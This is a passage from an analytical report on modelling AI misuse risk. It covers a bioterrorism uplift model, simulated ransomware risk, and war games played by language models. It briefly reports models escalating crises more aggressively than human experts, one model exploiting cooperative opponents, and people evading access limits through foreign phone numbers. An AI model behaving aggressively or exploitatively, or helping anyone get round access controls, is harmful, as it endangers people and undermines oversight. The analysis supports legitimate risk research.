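Cost and probability are closely related when an attacker can pay to try again. If one try at a step costs $2,000 and works 20% of the time, passing the step costs $10,000 on average. Raising the chance to 40% halves that cost. This relationship doesn't hold when a failure ends the attempt, for instance because the police arrest the attacker, which is a good reason to measure probability for activities that are hard to retry after a failure. Murray and colleagues also think probability may suit more kinds of risk than cost does.

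### How long people keep trying

So far each step has had a fixed chance of success, but people who work longer are more likely to succeed. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built this into a model of attempts by novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The expected harm per year is

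harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, and p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t. The function f(t) describes how long people work before they stop. The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries, with each length of time weighted by how common it is.

The uplift from an AI system that answers every request is the harm calculated with the success curve for that system, minus the harm calculated with the curve for no AI:

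uplift = a × D × ∫ [p_AI(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

The paper's equation for the case without AI must contain a misprint. In it, p(t) has the subscript for the unrestricted system, although the definitions just above include a separate curve for no AI. With the printed subscript, the risk without AI would equal the risk with unrestricted AI, so the uplift would be zero however capable the system was.

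Righetti estimated laboratory success in the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biosecurity experts and forecasters, the median respondent gave people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject a 0.8% chance of making an influenza virus after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. To estimate how long people would keep trying, Righetti used case studies of terrorist plots, the survey and, as a check, data on how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. He concluded that each doubling of the time roughly halves the number of people still trying.

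| When they give up | Share of those who try for at least a month | Chance of success | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 months | 68% | about 0% | 0% |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| After 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| Everyone | 100% | | 0.97% |

This simplified calculation gives everyone in a row the chance of success at the start of that row's period. The average chance is about 1%, the rate Righetti uses. The 8% of people who last at least a year account for 58% of the successes here and 63% in his own calculation.

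If AI guaranteed success to everyone who lasted a year but helped nobody else, the average would rise only to 8.4%, so AI can't add ten points to the average without helping people who give up sooner. Righetti similarly concludes that a large effect would require AI to substantially speed up novices within three to six months.

AI may also change how long people persist. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt needs. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that an analyst can make all of them cautious. If AI instead kept people motivated for twice as long without improving anyone's skill, the shares in the last three rows of the table would double, and so would the average chance of success, to about 1.9%.

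### Righetti's model of an epidemic attack

Righetti, a researcher at the institute GovAI, used a longer chain to estimate what a laboratory trial's result would mean for the risk of an epidemic. His report considers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An attack counts as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 deaths. Six factors multiply to give the deaths per year:

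people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

*Operational success* means overcoming the practical obstacles outside an ideal laboratory, including the risk of detection by the police. Righetti estimates the chance of operational success only for people who could already succeed in the laboratory, because they are probably more capable than average.

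He imagines an AI system that, in a three-month randomised trial, enables an additional 10% of people with bachelor's degrees to make an influenza virus. It also helps such people write attack plans that an expert panel scores at 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for internet-only teams in RAND's planning study. The estimates are for a system without safeguards. Arrows in the table show what changes.

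| Risk factor | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic after a release | 20% | 20% | 20% |
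| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The evidence behind these numbers varies widely. Righetti used American degree statistics to estimate the number of people, removed those who could not afford the equipment and scaled the result up to the world. One of his methods for estimating operational success was to multiply the chances of getting past four obstacles, each with a 30% failure rate, which gives about 24%. He compared this with a database in which 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon had succeeded. For the chance of an epidemic, he multiplied three judgements, 40%, 50% and 80%, and rounded the result from 16% to 20%. He based the number of deaths on natural epidemics.

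Operational success stays the same in the scenario even though AI now helps with planning. Righetti assumes that the lower ability of the extra people who get through the laboratory stage roughly offsets this help.

He estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). His central estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, although most years would have no deaths from such an attack and a rare year could have millions.

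In a further scenario, AI also helps identify a pathogen that could cause a major epidemic. The number of people who could make a virus doesn't change, but epidemics become more likely and deadlier. The central estimates are then 1.3% and 52,000 deaths a year.

### Where the sevenfold rise comes from

Anyone can check the main result by multiplying the rounded figures in the table. For people with doctorates and no AI, 150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million × 20% gives 0.12% a year. Each group's yearly chance is small enough to add to the others.

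| Group | Annual chance without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 1.14% |

The totals are close to Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%, but the imagined trial would measure little of the rise between them. Raising only the laboratory success of people with bachelor's degrees, from 1% to 11%, increases the total from 0.16% to 0.47%. The total rises less than threefold because this group accounts for only about a fifth of the risk without AI. Also doubling the laboratory success of people with doctorates brings the total to 0.59%, and the tenfold improvement for everyone else then brings it to 0.69%. The remaining rise to 1.14% comes from Righetti's assumption that AI would double the share of people without doctorates who try.

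Righetti's inference from the trial to the 11% figure is also open to question. His 1% baseline is an average over people who mostly give up within three months, while the trial would measure people who work for all three. If AI raised the chance of success by ten percentage points at three, six and twelve months, and people who stopped before three months still failed, his figures for how long people persist would imply an average of about 4%, not 11%. The annual chance of an epidemic would then rise to 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The average would reach 11% only if AI helped much more in longer attempts, or enabled people who now give up early to succeed.

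With the other factors fixed, raising laboratory success among people with bachelor's degrees by ten percentage points adds 0.31 percentage points to the annual chance, whether their baseline is 1% or the 6.6% of the Active Site trial's internet group. The higher baseline lowers the risk ratio from 2.9 to 1.9. In that trial, the 95% interval for the effect of mid-2025 models had an upper limit of about seven percentage points, so those models probably did not meet Righetti's laboratory condition, although the tasks and participants were not identical.

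### Checking the published figures

The figures for deaths don't match as well. Multiplying the rounded values gives about 4,000 deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with it, twice Righetti's central estimates, and rounding can't explain the difference. His published results are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation, which varies every factor over a range, while 2.5 million deaths per epidemic looks like a mean. If the number of deaths follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, with 90% of it between his limits of 0.1 and 10 million, the mean is 2.7 million and the median is one million.

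The difference matters because Righetti calls his results "expected deaths", which should be means, and rare catastrophes pull the mean far above the median. His 90% interval for deaths without AI runs from 146 to 35,000. If the simulated results are also lognormal, their means are about four times their medians, which gives roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. Righetti values the increase at about $100 billion a year, using $8.75 million per life. Using the means would raise that to more than $400 billion.

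The number of capable people doesn't match exactly either. The rounded table gives 124,000 without AI, but Righetti reports 89,000. Part of the difference arises because the summary table rounds his detailed estimate of laboratory success for "everyone else" from 0.05% to 0.1%. Using 0.05% reduces the total to 98,000.

Righetti's summary tables describe operational success as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his detailed table shows that it is the share who succeed. He also gives three different values for people without doctorates: 26% in most tables, 33% in the executive summary and 50% in the text. With these values, the annual chance with AI would be 1.1%, 1.4% and 2.0%, respectively.

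A reader who took the label "caught or stopped" literally would calculate a risk of 0.18% without AI, close enough to the published 0.15% to seem right. The same mistake would give 2.7% with AI, far from the published 1.05%. A check therefore has to cover the scenario with AI as well as the baseline.

### What the reviewers estimated

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own ranges for each factor. They could depart from the formula in their final estimates.

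| | Annual chance without AI | With AI | Deaths per year without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers' median | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers' median 90% interval for the chance with AI was 0.1% to 3.3%. Their estimate of the relative increase was close to Righetti's, a factor of six compared with his seven, but their increase in percentage points was only a little more than half as large as his. GovAI's online summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, also gives 0.1% and 0.6%, so readers may see either pair of numbers presented as the main result.

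This agreement is weaker support than 11 independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning. He acknowledges that giving them more information risked anchoring them to his views. The medians also hide large disagreements. For several factors, some reviewers' 90% ranges didn't overlap.

Taking the median of each quantity separately can produce combinations that no reviewer believes. The specialists' median chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median number of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Together, those figures would imply that AI more than halves the number of deaths per epidemic, which nothing in the scenario suggests.

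### Stages that nobody has tested

Righetti cites Peppin and colleagues (2024) among the researchers who consider the discussion of AI and bioterrorism speculative. One such objection is that studies test only a stage or two of the chain, such as finding information or writing a plan. If participants in a trial write better plans, that doesn't show that anyone would carry them out, or that the result would spread.

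Righetti's model addresses this objection by including a factor for every stage from having the means to the number of deaths, so someone who disagrees with the result can replace a particular number. It also shows how the remaining stages limit the effect of AI. If every person with a bachelor's degree could make the virus and nothing else changed, the annual chance of an epidemic in the model would be about 3%.

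Righetti rates the evidence as high for only two factors, the number of people with the means and the number of deaths. He rates it as low for laboratory success, the share of those people who try, and the chance of an epidemic. More trials can improve the estimate of laboratory success, but no trial can measure how many people would attempt mass murder.

Historical records provide a partial check on that factor. Multiplying 20 million people with bachelor's degrees by 0.03 per million gives 0.6 attempts a year, or 18 in 30 years. A search of case studies for Righetti's report found about two people with such degrees who might have pursued an epidemic weapon. He set the rate above what the record suggests partly because authorities don't publish every case. For the poison ricin, some experts he consulted believed the true number of people in the United States with such intentions was more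 than 30 times the official figure.

People with doctorates account for most of the risk without AI. Righetti's 90% interval for the share of them who try each year runs from 0.03 to 3 per million. The formula multiplies this share by all the other factors, so the group's contribution is a hundred times larger at the top of the interval than at the bottom, even if a trial has measured laboratory success exactly.

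## Simulating the activity many times over

Every factor in Righetti's model is uncertain, so he used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the range of possible results. Researchers also apply the word "simulation" to two other methods, which they use to answer different questions.

A *Monte Carlo simulation* repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and shows how much the result varies. The formula stays the same throughout, so the simulation can't reveal a step or a reaction that the formula leaves out.

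In an *agent-based model*, simulated attackers and defenders follow rules and respond to one another over time. The model can show how defences might catch up with a new threat, provided the rules resemble real behaviour.

In a *war game*, people or AI systems play the two sides and make their own decisions. Human players can do things that no modeller thought of, but each game may take hours and produces only one outcome.

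### Drawing the inputs at random

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the yearly harm from a type of fraud when fraudsters use AI. Experts have given these invented estimates.

| Risk factor | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 12 | 4 to 36 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 3 | 1 to 9 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 8% | 4% to 16% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $0.2 million to $5 million |

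The analyst first fits a distribution, a curve showing how likely each value is, to each estimate. Lognormal curves fit these estimates, with half of the values below the middle estimate and 5% beyond each end of the range. The computer then draws one value from each factor's curve, multiplies the four values and stores the result. Five runs might look like this.

| Run | Actors | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Harm per year |
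|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 7% | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 10% | $3.0 million | $12.0 million |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6% | $0.9 million | $1.0 million |
| 4 | 31 | 5 | 11% | $2.5 million | $42.6 million |
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 9% | $1.1 million | $2.4 million |

The median of these five results is $2.4 million and the mean is $11.9 million. After many thousands of runs, the median settles at about $2.9 million and the mean at $7.9 million, and 90% of the results lie between $0.3 million and $30 million. Multiplying the lowest values of the four factors together, and then the highest, would give a far wider range, from $32,000 to $259 million. The simulated range is narrower because the four factors are rarely all near their lowest values, or all near their highest, in the same run.

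The mean is so much higher than the median because the factors are multiplied, and doubling a number adds more than halving it takes away. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be half or double their middle value. Their product then has a 25% chance of being a quarter of its middle value, a 50% chance of equalling it, and a 25% chance of being four times as large. The median is still the middle value, but the mean is 1.56 times that. In the fraud example, only about a quarter of the runs exceed the mean. The skew can be stronger, as when SaferAI simulated a ransomware model with its human experts' estimates and the mean was above the 75th percentile of the results.

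More runs make the calculation more precise but don't improve the inputs. With 10,000 runs, the mean in the fraud example would typically be off by about 3% because of random sampling. If the experts overestimated the number of actors by 50%, the mean would also be 50% too high, regardless of the number of runs.

The range also doesn't show how harm varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues explain that the randomness in their simulation reflects uncertainty about the inputs, not luck in the outcomes. Covering both would take a second loop that simulates many possible years for each set of inputs. Murray and colleagues left this out to keep the model simple.

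To estimate uplift, an analyst has to run the model with and without AI, and should reuse the same random draws for everything that AI doesn't change. If AI only raises the chance of success by a factor of 1.6, harm with AI will be 1.6 times the baseline in every pair of runs, although the harm itself may be anywhere from $0.3 million to $30 million. The effect of AI can therefore be much more certain than the level of risk. SaferAI's charts compare the AI-assisted results with the *mean* of the baseline, so the error bars mostly show uncertainty about the level of risk.

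### SaferAI's distributions and network

SaferAI had to turn each expert's best guess and range into a distribution. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues chose the Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, so the computer can't draw a 110% chance of success. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they chose the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is

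mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If the lowest value is 1, the most likely is 10 and the highest is 60, the mean is 16.8. The team treats an expert's best guess as the most likely value because earlier studies found that people tend to report that value when asked for an estimate.

A PERT distribution has a fixed maximum, which rules out absurd values but also rare disasters. The experts' ranges also describe uncertainty about the average harm, not how much harm varies from one attack to another. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate total harm when a few attacks cause most of it, and they recommend modelling such extremes separately.

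The team connected the factors in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Arrows run from an AI model's benchmark score to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of passing each stage and the damage, so entering a new score changes all of these. The network then multiplies the chances of stages that must all succeed, and combines the chances of alternative routes when only one needs to succeed.

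*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives three reasons for not mapping every possible path through a typical company's computers: data on particular networks are scarce, one network could not represent all the others, and experts would have had to estimate far too many numbers. However, leaving an arrow out of a model assumes that one factor does not affect another. These models, for example, do not let defenders respond to AI-assisted attacks. SaferAI justifies this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster.

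In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's estimates. Suppose one expert believes there are 10 attackers who each make 2 attempts, and another believes there are 40 who each make 8. Keeping each expert's answers together gives either 20 or 320 attempts, with an average of 170. If the computer mixed their answers, some runs would have 80 attempts, a number neither expert believes, and the average would fall to 125.

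This preserves disagreement between experts but not every link between the factors. An expert who is unsure how well companies defend themselves should expect every stage to be harder if defences are strong. SaferAI's models don't make the draws for different stages rise and fall together, so they probably understate how often an attack is easy at every stage or hard at every stage.

### Results from nine cyberattack models

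SaferAI built nine models of activities ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. It compared the baseline with the best AI of autumn 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that reliably solves every task in the two benchmarks. It used the simulated experts' estimates for these comparisons.

In seven of the nine models, the expected harm was higher with 2025 AI than without it. Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where, according to the simulated experts, AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

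Part of the apparent fall comes from the shape of the estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For example, a baseline quantity with a range of 1–60 and a most likely value of 10 has a PERT mean of 16.8. If an expert raises the most likely value to 11 but narrows the range to 5–20, the mean falls to 11.5. The model would then show AI reducing this quantity by almost a third, although the expert's best guess went up.

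SaferAI measured how much each factor contributed to the changes by taking the logarithm of its ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the factors' shares add up to the whole change. If AI multiplies the number of actors by 1.2, attempts per actor by 1.5 and the chance of success by 1.6, their shares are about 17%, 38% and 44%. No factor dominated across the nine models, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor.

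The effect also differed by stage of attack. SaferAI used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that divides attacks into 14 stages. According to the paper's summary, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. The detailed results also include moving between machines and gaining higher privileges. Getting in was one of the most important stages in many models, but in some models its chance of success fell. The team did not ask for new estimates when a stage already had at least an 85% chance of success, so the models could show little benefit from AI there. Even with new estimates, the chance of success at such a stage could have risen by a factor of at most 1.18.

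SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers. It considers the results more useful for comparing risks and seeing the direction of change, although even the direction is doubtful where changing the shape of the estimates can reverse it.

### Ransomware against small companies

One model covers criminal groups of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data and lock their files. The table gives the most likely values, with 90% ranges in brackets.

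| Risk factor | Baseline | AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Getting in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
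| Moving between machines | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Locking files | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Recovery cost per victim | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5 million) | $703,000 ($279,000–$1.8 million) | $761,000 ($381,000–$1.5 million) |

The baseline values for the five stages in the table, combined with those for four other stages, give a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds. Changing only the five to their values for 2025 AI raises the chance to 10.4%.

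SaferAI's published totals with and without AI are not directly comparable, because it calculated the baseline by multiplying best guesses and the figure for 2025 AI with a Monte Carlo simulation. When a simulated product is skewed, its most common value can be far below what you get by multiplying the most common value of each factor. Multiplying best guesses in both cases gives an increase by a factor of about 2.4. Comparing the published totals would suggest almost no effect, since the baseline is $102 million a year and the most common simulated result with AI is $103 million (90% range $9 million to $1.7 billion). Similarly, comparing the baseline's 6.4% chance of success with the simulation's most common value of 1.6% would wrongly suggest that AI makes attacks four times less likely to succeed.

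The baseline rests on rough estimates. To get ten groups, the team started with 700 criminal partners of ransomware providers and assumed that a third were groups of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of those groups attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and locked data, and that 29% of those got in by exploiting a software flaw. The team estimated the number of attempts a year in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200.

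As a check, SaferAI scaled up the model's ransom income to all such criminals and got about $600 million a year, close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This suggests that the baseline is roughly the right size. However, the comparison does not test the estimated effect of AI, and errors in the baseline could cancel out in the total.

The human experts' estimates for this model implied a larger increase than the simulated experts' did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

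### Borrowing a distribution from something similar

When there are no records of losses involving AI, an analyst can use a distribution from a similar activity. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. Its example is a delivery business that uses AI, but the idea could also apply to misuse.

One way is to take the distribution for an older technology and add a small chance of an extreme outcome:

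F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_old(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

Here F(t) is the probability that a loss is no larger than t, and ε is the probability that an event comes from the extreme distribution. Suppose ordinary losses average $1 million, extreme ones average $100 million and ε is 2%. The mean loss is then $2.98 million, and two-thirds of it comes from the extreme events. Experts choose ε, so their judgement largely determines the estimate.

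Alternatively, the analyst starts with the distribution for the activity without AI, refits it as results with AI arrive, and tests whether its shape still fits the data. Until the first results arrive, the estimated effect of AI is zero by assumption, so the estimate is a convenient placeholder but not evidence that AI is harmless.

Perrier compares a business with no AI, with AI only in its warehouse, and with AI at all three stages of forecasting, picking and delivery. He links the stages in two ways. A *copula* makes continuous quantities, such as delays, vary together. A *Markov chain* moves the system between states, such as working and broken, with a set probability for each move.

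| Invented logistics example | No AI | AI in the warehouse | AI at all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula: mean loss | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Copula: mean of the worst 5% | 50.5 | 44.8 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain: mean loss | 39.6 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| Markov chain: mean of the worst 5% | 129.8 | 165.6 | 210.8 |

The two methods give different results on whether AI reduces the average loss. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average but makes extreme losses worse. The copula results for full AI fit this conclusion, but in the Markov chain the average rises too. He also built a small chance of severe AI failure into the example, so the worse extreme losses are an assumption rather than a finding.

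One of these assumptions doesn't work as he intended. When the AI forecaster fails, the simulation draws the "large" error from a distribution with a mean of about 3.7 percentage points, but the typical size of an ordinary error is about eight. The supposedly extreme errors are therefore usually smaller than the ordinary ones. He could have caught the mistake by drawing a few hundred values and looking at them.

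An analyst who borrows a loss distribution from another setting to model AI misuse has to argue that the same factors determine the size of the loss in both. Ransomware losses from before AI might be a reasonable model for AI-assisted ransomware if the ransom still depends mainly on what victims can pay. They would be a poor model if AI let one group attack thousands of companies at once through the same flaw, because the losses would no longer be independent. The source must also record small and large losses equally well. A database of famous breaches would make the average attack look far too costly.

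New data can show whether a distribution fits ordinary losses much sooner than it can for extreme ones. If 2% of events are extreme, 50 observations have a 36% chance of including none. An analyst would need about 150 observations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about 3,000 if the rate were 0.1%. A borrowed distribution could therefore pass every test for years and still be wrong about extreme losses, which matter most.

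### Attackers and defenders who adapt

In all of these calculations, the chance of success stays fixed during a run. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month, and AI raises their chance of success from 5% to 8%. A model with a fixed chance predicts 96 successes in a year instead of 60. If defenders respond and cut the chance by a tenth each month, the total is 57. Attackers do better than the 5% baseline for the first five months and worse after that. The result depends on whether defenders would have made the same improvements without AI, so an agent-based model also needs a rule for how defenders behave without AI.

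Recent models of cyberattacks include such reactions, but they often don't compare attacks with and without AI. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) is an evolutionary game, a model in which more successful strategies spread through a population. Its players can launch an AI-assisted attack or not attack, and can deploy AI-assisted defence or none. Removing AI would therefore remove every attack, so the model can't show how much AI adds to existing crime. Adding a conventional attack as a third option would make that comparison possible.

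*The MAL Simulator* (2026) makes a more useful set of comparisons, though for defence. It tested four defenders in 100 simulated attacks for each type of attacker. Two had learned by trial and error, one followed a simple rule, and one did nothing. The rule was to activate a defence for a machine as soon as an attack on it became visible. When the alarms were always right, this rule did about as well as one of the learned defenders. In that case, comparing the learned defender only with the one that did nothing would have credited AI with a benefit that a simple rule also provides.

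The error rate of the alarms affected the defenders' results more than the attackers did. It was the only condition the developers varied that had a statistically significant effect, even though it rose only from zero to 1%. A simulation with perfect alarms could therefore misrepresent a real network.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes contests in which AI agents attack and defend at the same time. The researchers compared contests in which neither side, only the attacker or only the defender received strategic advice calculated with game theory. All the agents used the same language model, so the contests measure the effect of the advice, not the effect of AI. The advice could also backfire, apparently because attackers kept trying routes that no longer worked.

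### War games and artificial players

A war game could measure uplift directly if the organisers randomly decided which human teams got AI. They would need to vary each side's access to AI separately, as in this invented example.

| Attackers' chance of success | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 30% | 15% |
| Attackers with AI | 50% | 28% |

AI raises the attackers' chance of success by 20 percentage points against defenders without AI and by 13 points against defenders who have it. If both sides get AI at once, the chance falls slightly, from 30% to 28%. An organiser who tested only the cases where neither side or both sides have AI would see almost no change and miss two large effects that nearly cancel out.

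Detecting the rise from 30% to 50% with the usual 80% power would take about 90 games in each of those two conditions. Few organisers could find enough experts, which is a reason to replace the players with language models. A computer can run thousands of games overnight, but extra games only give a more precise estimate of how the language models behave. If people would escalate a crisis in 40% of games and the models do so in 60%, then 10,000 games will give an estimate within about one percentage point of 60%, which is roughly 20 points too high for people.

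Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. Those models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

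Language models also differ from one another. *AI Arms and Influence* describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in games of cooperation, in which Google's model exploited cooperative opponents while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. The nuclear study found similar differences between newer models. If an organiser uses one model for every player, the results may therefore reflect that model's tendencies more than the crisis itself.

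*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does not claim that its artificial players mirror human decision-makers. One advantage it cites is that researchers can read the reasoning the models write down in private, which they usually can't do with people. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which has models bargain over Greenland, compares their behaviour with records of past crises but has no direct human baseline. It proposes having policy students or experts play the same game, with the same roles and eight possible actions. That would be a much better test, because differences between the models and people could no longer come from the rules or the situation.

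*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) comes closer, with sessions in which people play a 40-round cyber defence game against an AI opponent. The researchers also ran fully automated games on networks of two to ten machines. Automated defenders that modelled the attacker's thinking did slightly better than ordinary ones on networks of at least four machines, but the type of attacker made a larger difference. The paper states that these automated games are no substitute for the human sessions. They show that the program had learned to play, but they don't show how a person would play against it.

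The artificial player's likeness to a human matters less when the expected attacker is an AI agent. The organisers can then use the system whose behaviour they want to predict as the artificial player, with the same tools and instructions it would have in actual use. The defenders may still be people, though, and replacing them with language models would again raise the problem of whether the models behave like the people they stand in for.

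## What real incidents and patterns of use can show

Records of real attacks show what people did when they chose their own targets and methods, without the rules a simulation imposes. Researchers can use these records to estimate a baseline rate, see at which steps people used AI, and later check whether a model's prediction came true. The records are much weaker evidence of whether AI caused a change, because nobody assigned AI to attackers at random.

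The record of past biological attacks provides a baseline for checking a model's estimates. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet its deadliest biological attack in modern times, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. A model that treated everyone with the skill as a likely attacker would overestimate the number of attackers by a factor of many thousands.

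Records can also show where attempts fail. The cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 14 people, far fewer than it might have, because the cult had not worked out how to spread the chemical effectively. A study that tested only whether AI helps people make such an agent would miss the step that limited the harm.

### Why a rise after an AI release is weak evidence

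Suppose criminals commit 1,000 frauds in each of two years, and a new AI model comes out in between. If victims report 40% of the frauds in the first year and 60% in the second, the recorded number rises from 400 to 600 although the true number hasn't changed. News coverage of AI-assisted fraud could cause such a rise by itself, because more victims would recognise what had happened to them.

Improved defenses can mask a real effect of AI in incident counts. If AI doubles attackers' chance of success but new filters stop half of the attacks that would have succeeded, the number of successful attacks stays the same.

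Comparing attackers who use AI with attackers who don't can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as skill. In this invented example, skilled attackers succeed 40% of the time and unskilled ones 10%, with or without AI. If a larger share of the AI users are skilled, they will succeed more often as a group even though AI has no effect.

| | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
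| Skilled attackers | 80 | 20 |
| Unskilled attackers | 20 | 80 |
| Successes | 34 | 16 |

AI users succeed about 2.1 times as often, although AI has no effect at all. One way to judge such a ratio is the E-value, which Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest for incident data:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the observed risk ratio, and the E-value here is about 3.7. If a hidden trait were linked equally strongly to AI use and to success, it could explain the whole ratio only if it were at least 3.7 times as common among AI users as among non-users and made success at least 3.7 times as likely. In the example, skill is four times as common among AI users and makes success four times as likely, so it can explain the whole ratio.

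McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, found that large US banking groups that invested more in AI had higher operational losses per dollar of assets, driven by external fraud, problems with clients and system failures. Their data come from the banks' supervisors and should be less affected by selective reporting than news stories are. But banks that invest heavily in AI may also do more of their business online, where they are more exposed to fraud, so the difference in losses is not by itself an estimate of AI's effect.

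### Comparing with an unaffected group

A better design, which economists call *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in an activity that AI could affect with the change in a similar one that it couldn't. For example, if AI helps criminals write fraudulent text messages but doesn't help them copy bank cards with a device attached to a cash machine, researchers could compare the change in text-message fraud with the change in card copying.

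| Recorded crimes | Year before release | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by text message | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| Card copying | 400 | 480 | +20% |

If message fraud would also have grown by 20% without AI, it would have reached 1,200 cases, so AI added 300. If it would have grown by the same *number* of cases as card copying, it would have reached 1,080, so AI added 420. Two years of data can't show which assumption is right. An analyst needs several years of data from before the release to see whether the two crimes used to rise together, and whether they rose by the same percentage or by the same number of cases.

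The comparison also requires that AI not affect card copying, even indirectly. If criminals give up copying cards because message fraud has become easier, card copying grows more slowly than it would have without AI, and the estimated effect on message fraud is too large. The comparison also requires that nothing else change for only one of the crimes, such as a new duty on banks to report message fraud. Finally, the analyst needs a date that separates "before" from "after", which is hard to find when new models come out every few weeks and people take months to adopt them.

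Srivastava and Sah propose comparing places where the same rule starts at different times. If one country requires human approval of automated decisions two years before its neighbour does, the neighbour can serve as the comparison group. This could work for banks or hospitals, which have to follow local rules. It works less well for misuse, because attackers can get around national limits on access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who reached its models through foreign phone numbers and services that hid their location.

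Another proposed design compares cases just above and below a threshold. If a bank requires human review of payments above $10,000, payments of $9,900 and $10,100 should be almost alike except for the review, so a sudden difference in losses between them would suggest that automation affects losses. The design fails if fraudsters know the threshold and keep their payments just below it.

### Separating automation from the initial fault

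When software acts on its own, an investigator may want to know how much of a loss came from the original fault and how much from the automation that let the fault continue. Srivastava and Sah use the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, where the software was an ordinary trading program from 2012, not a modern AI system.

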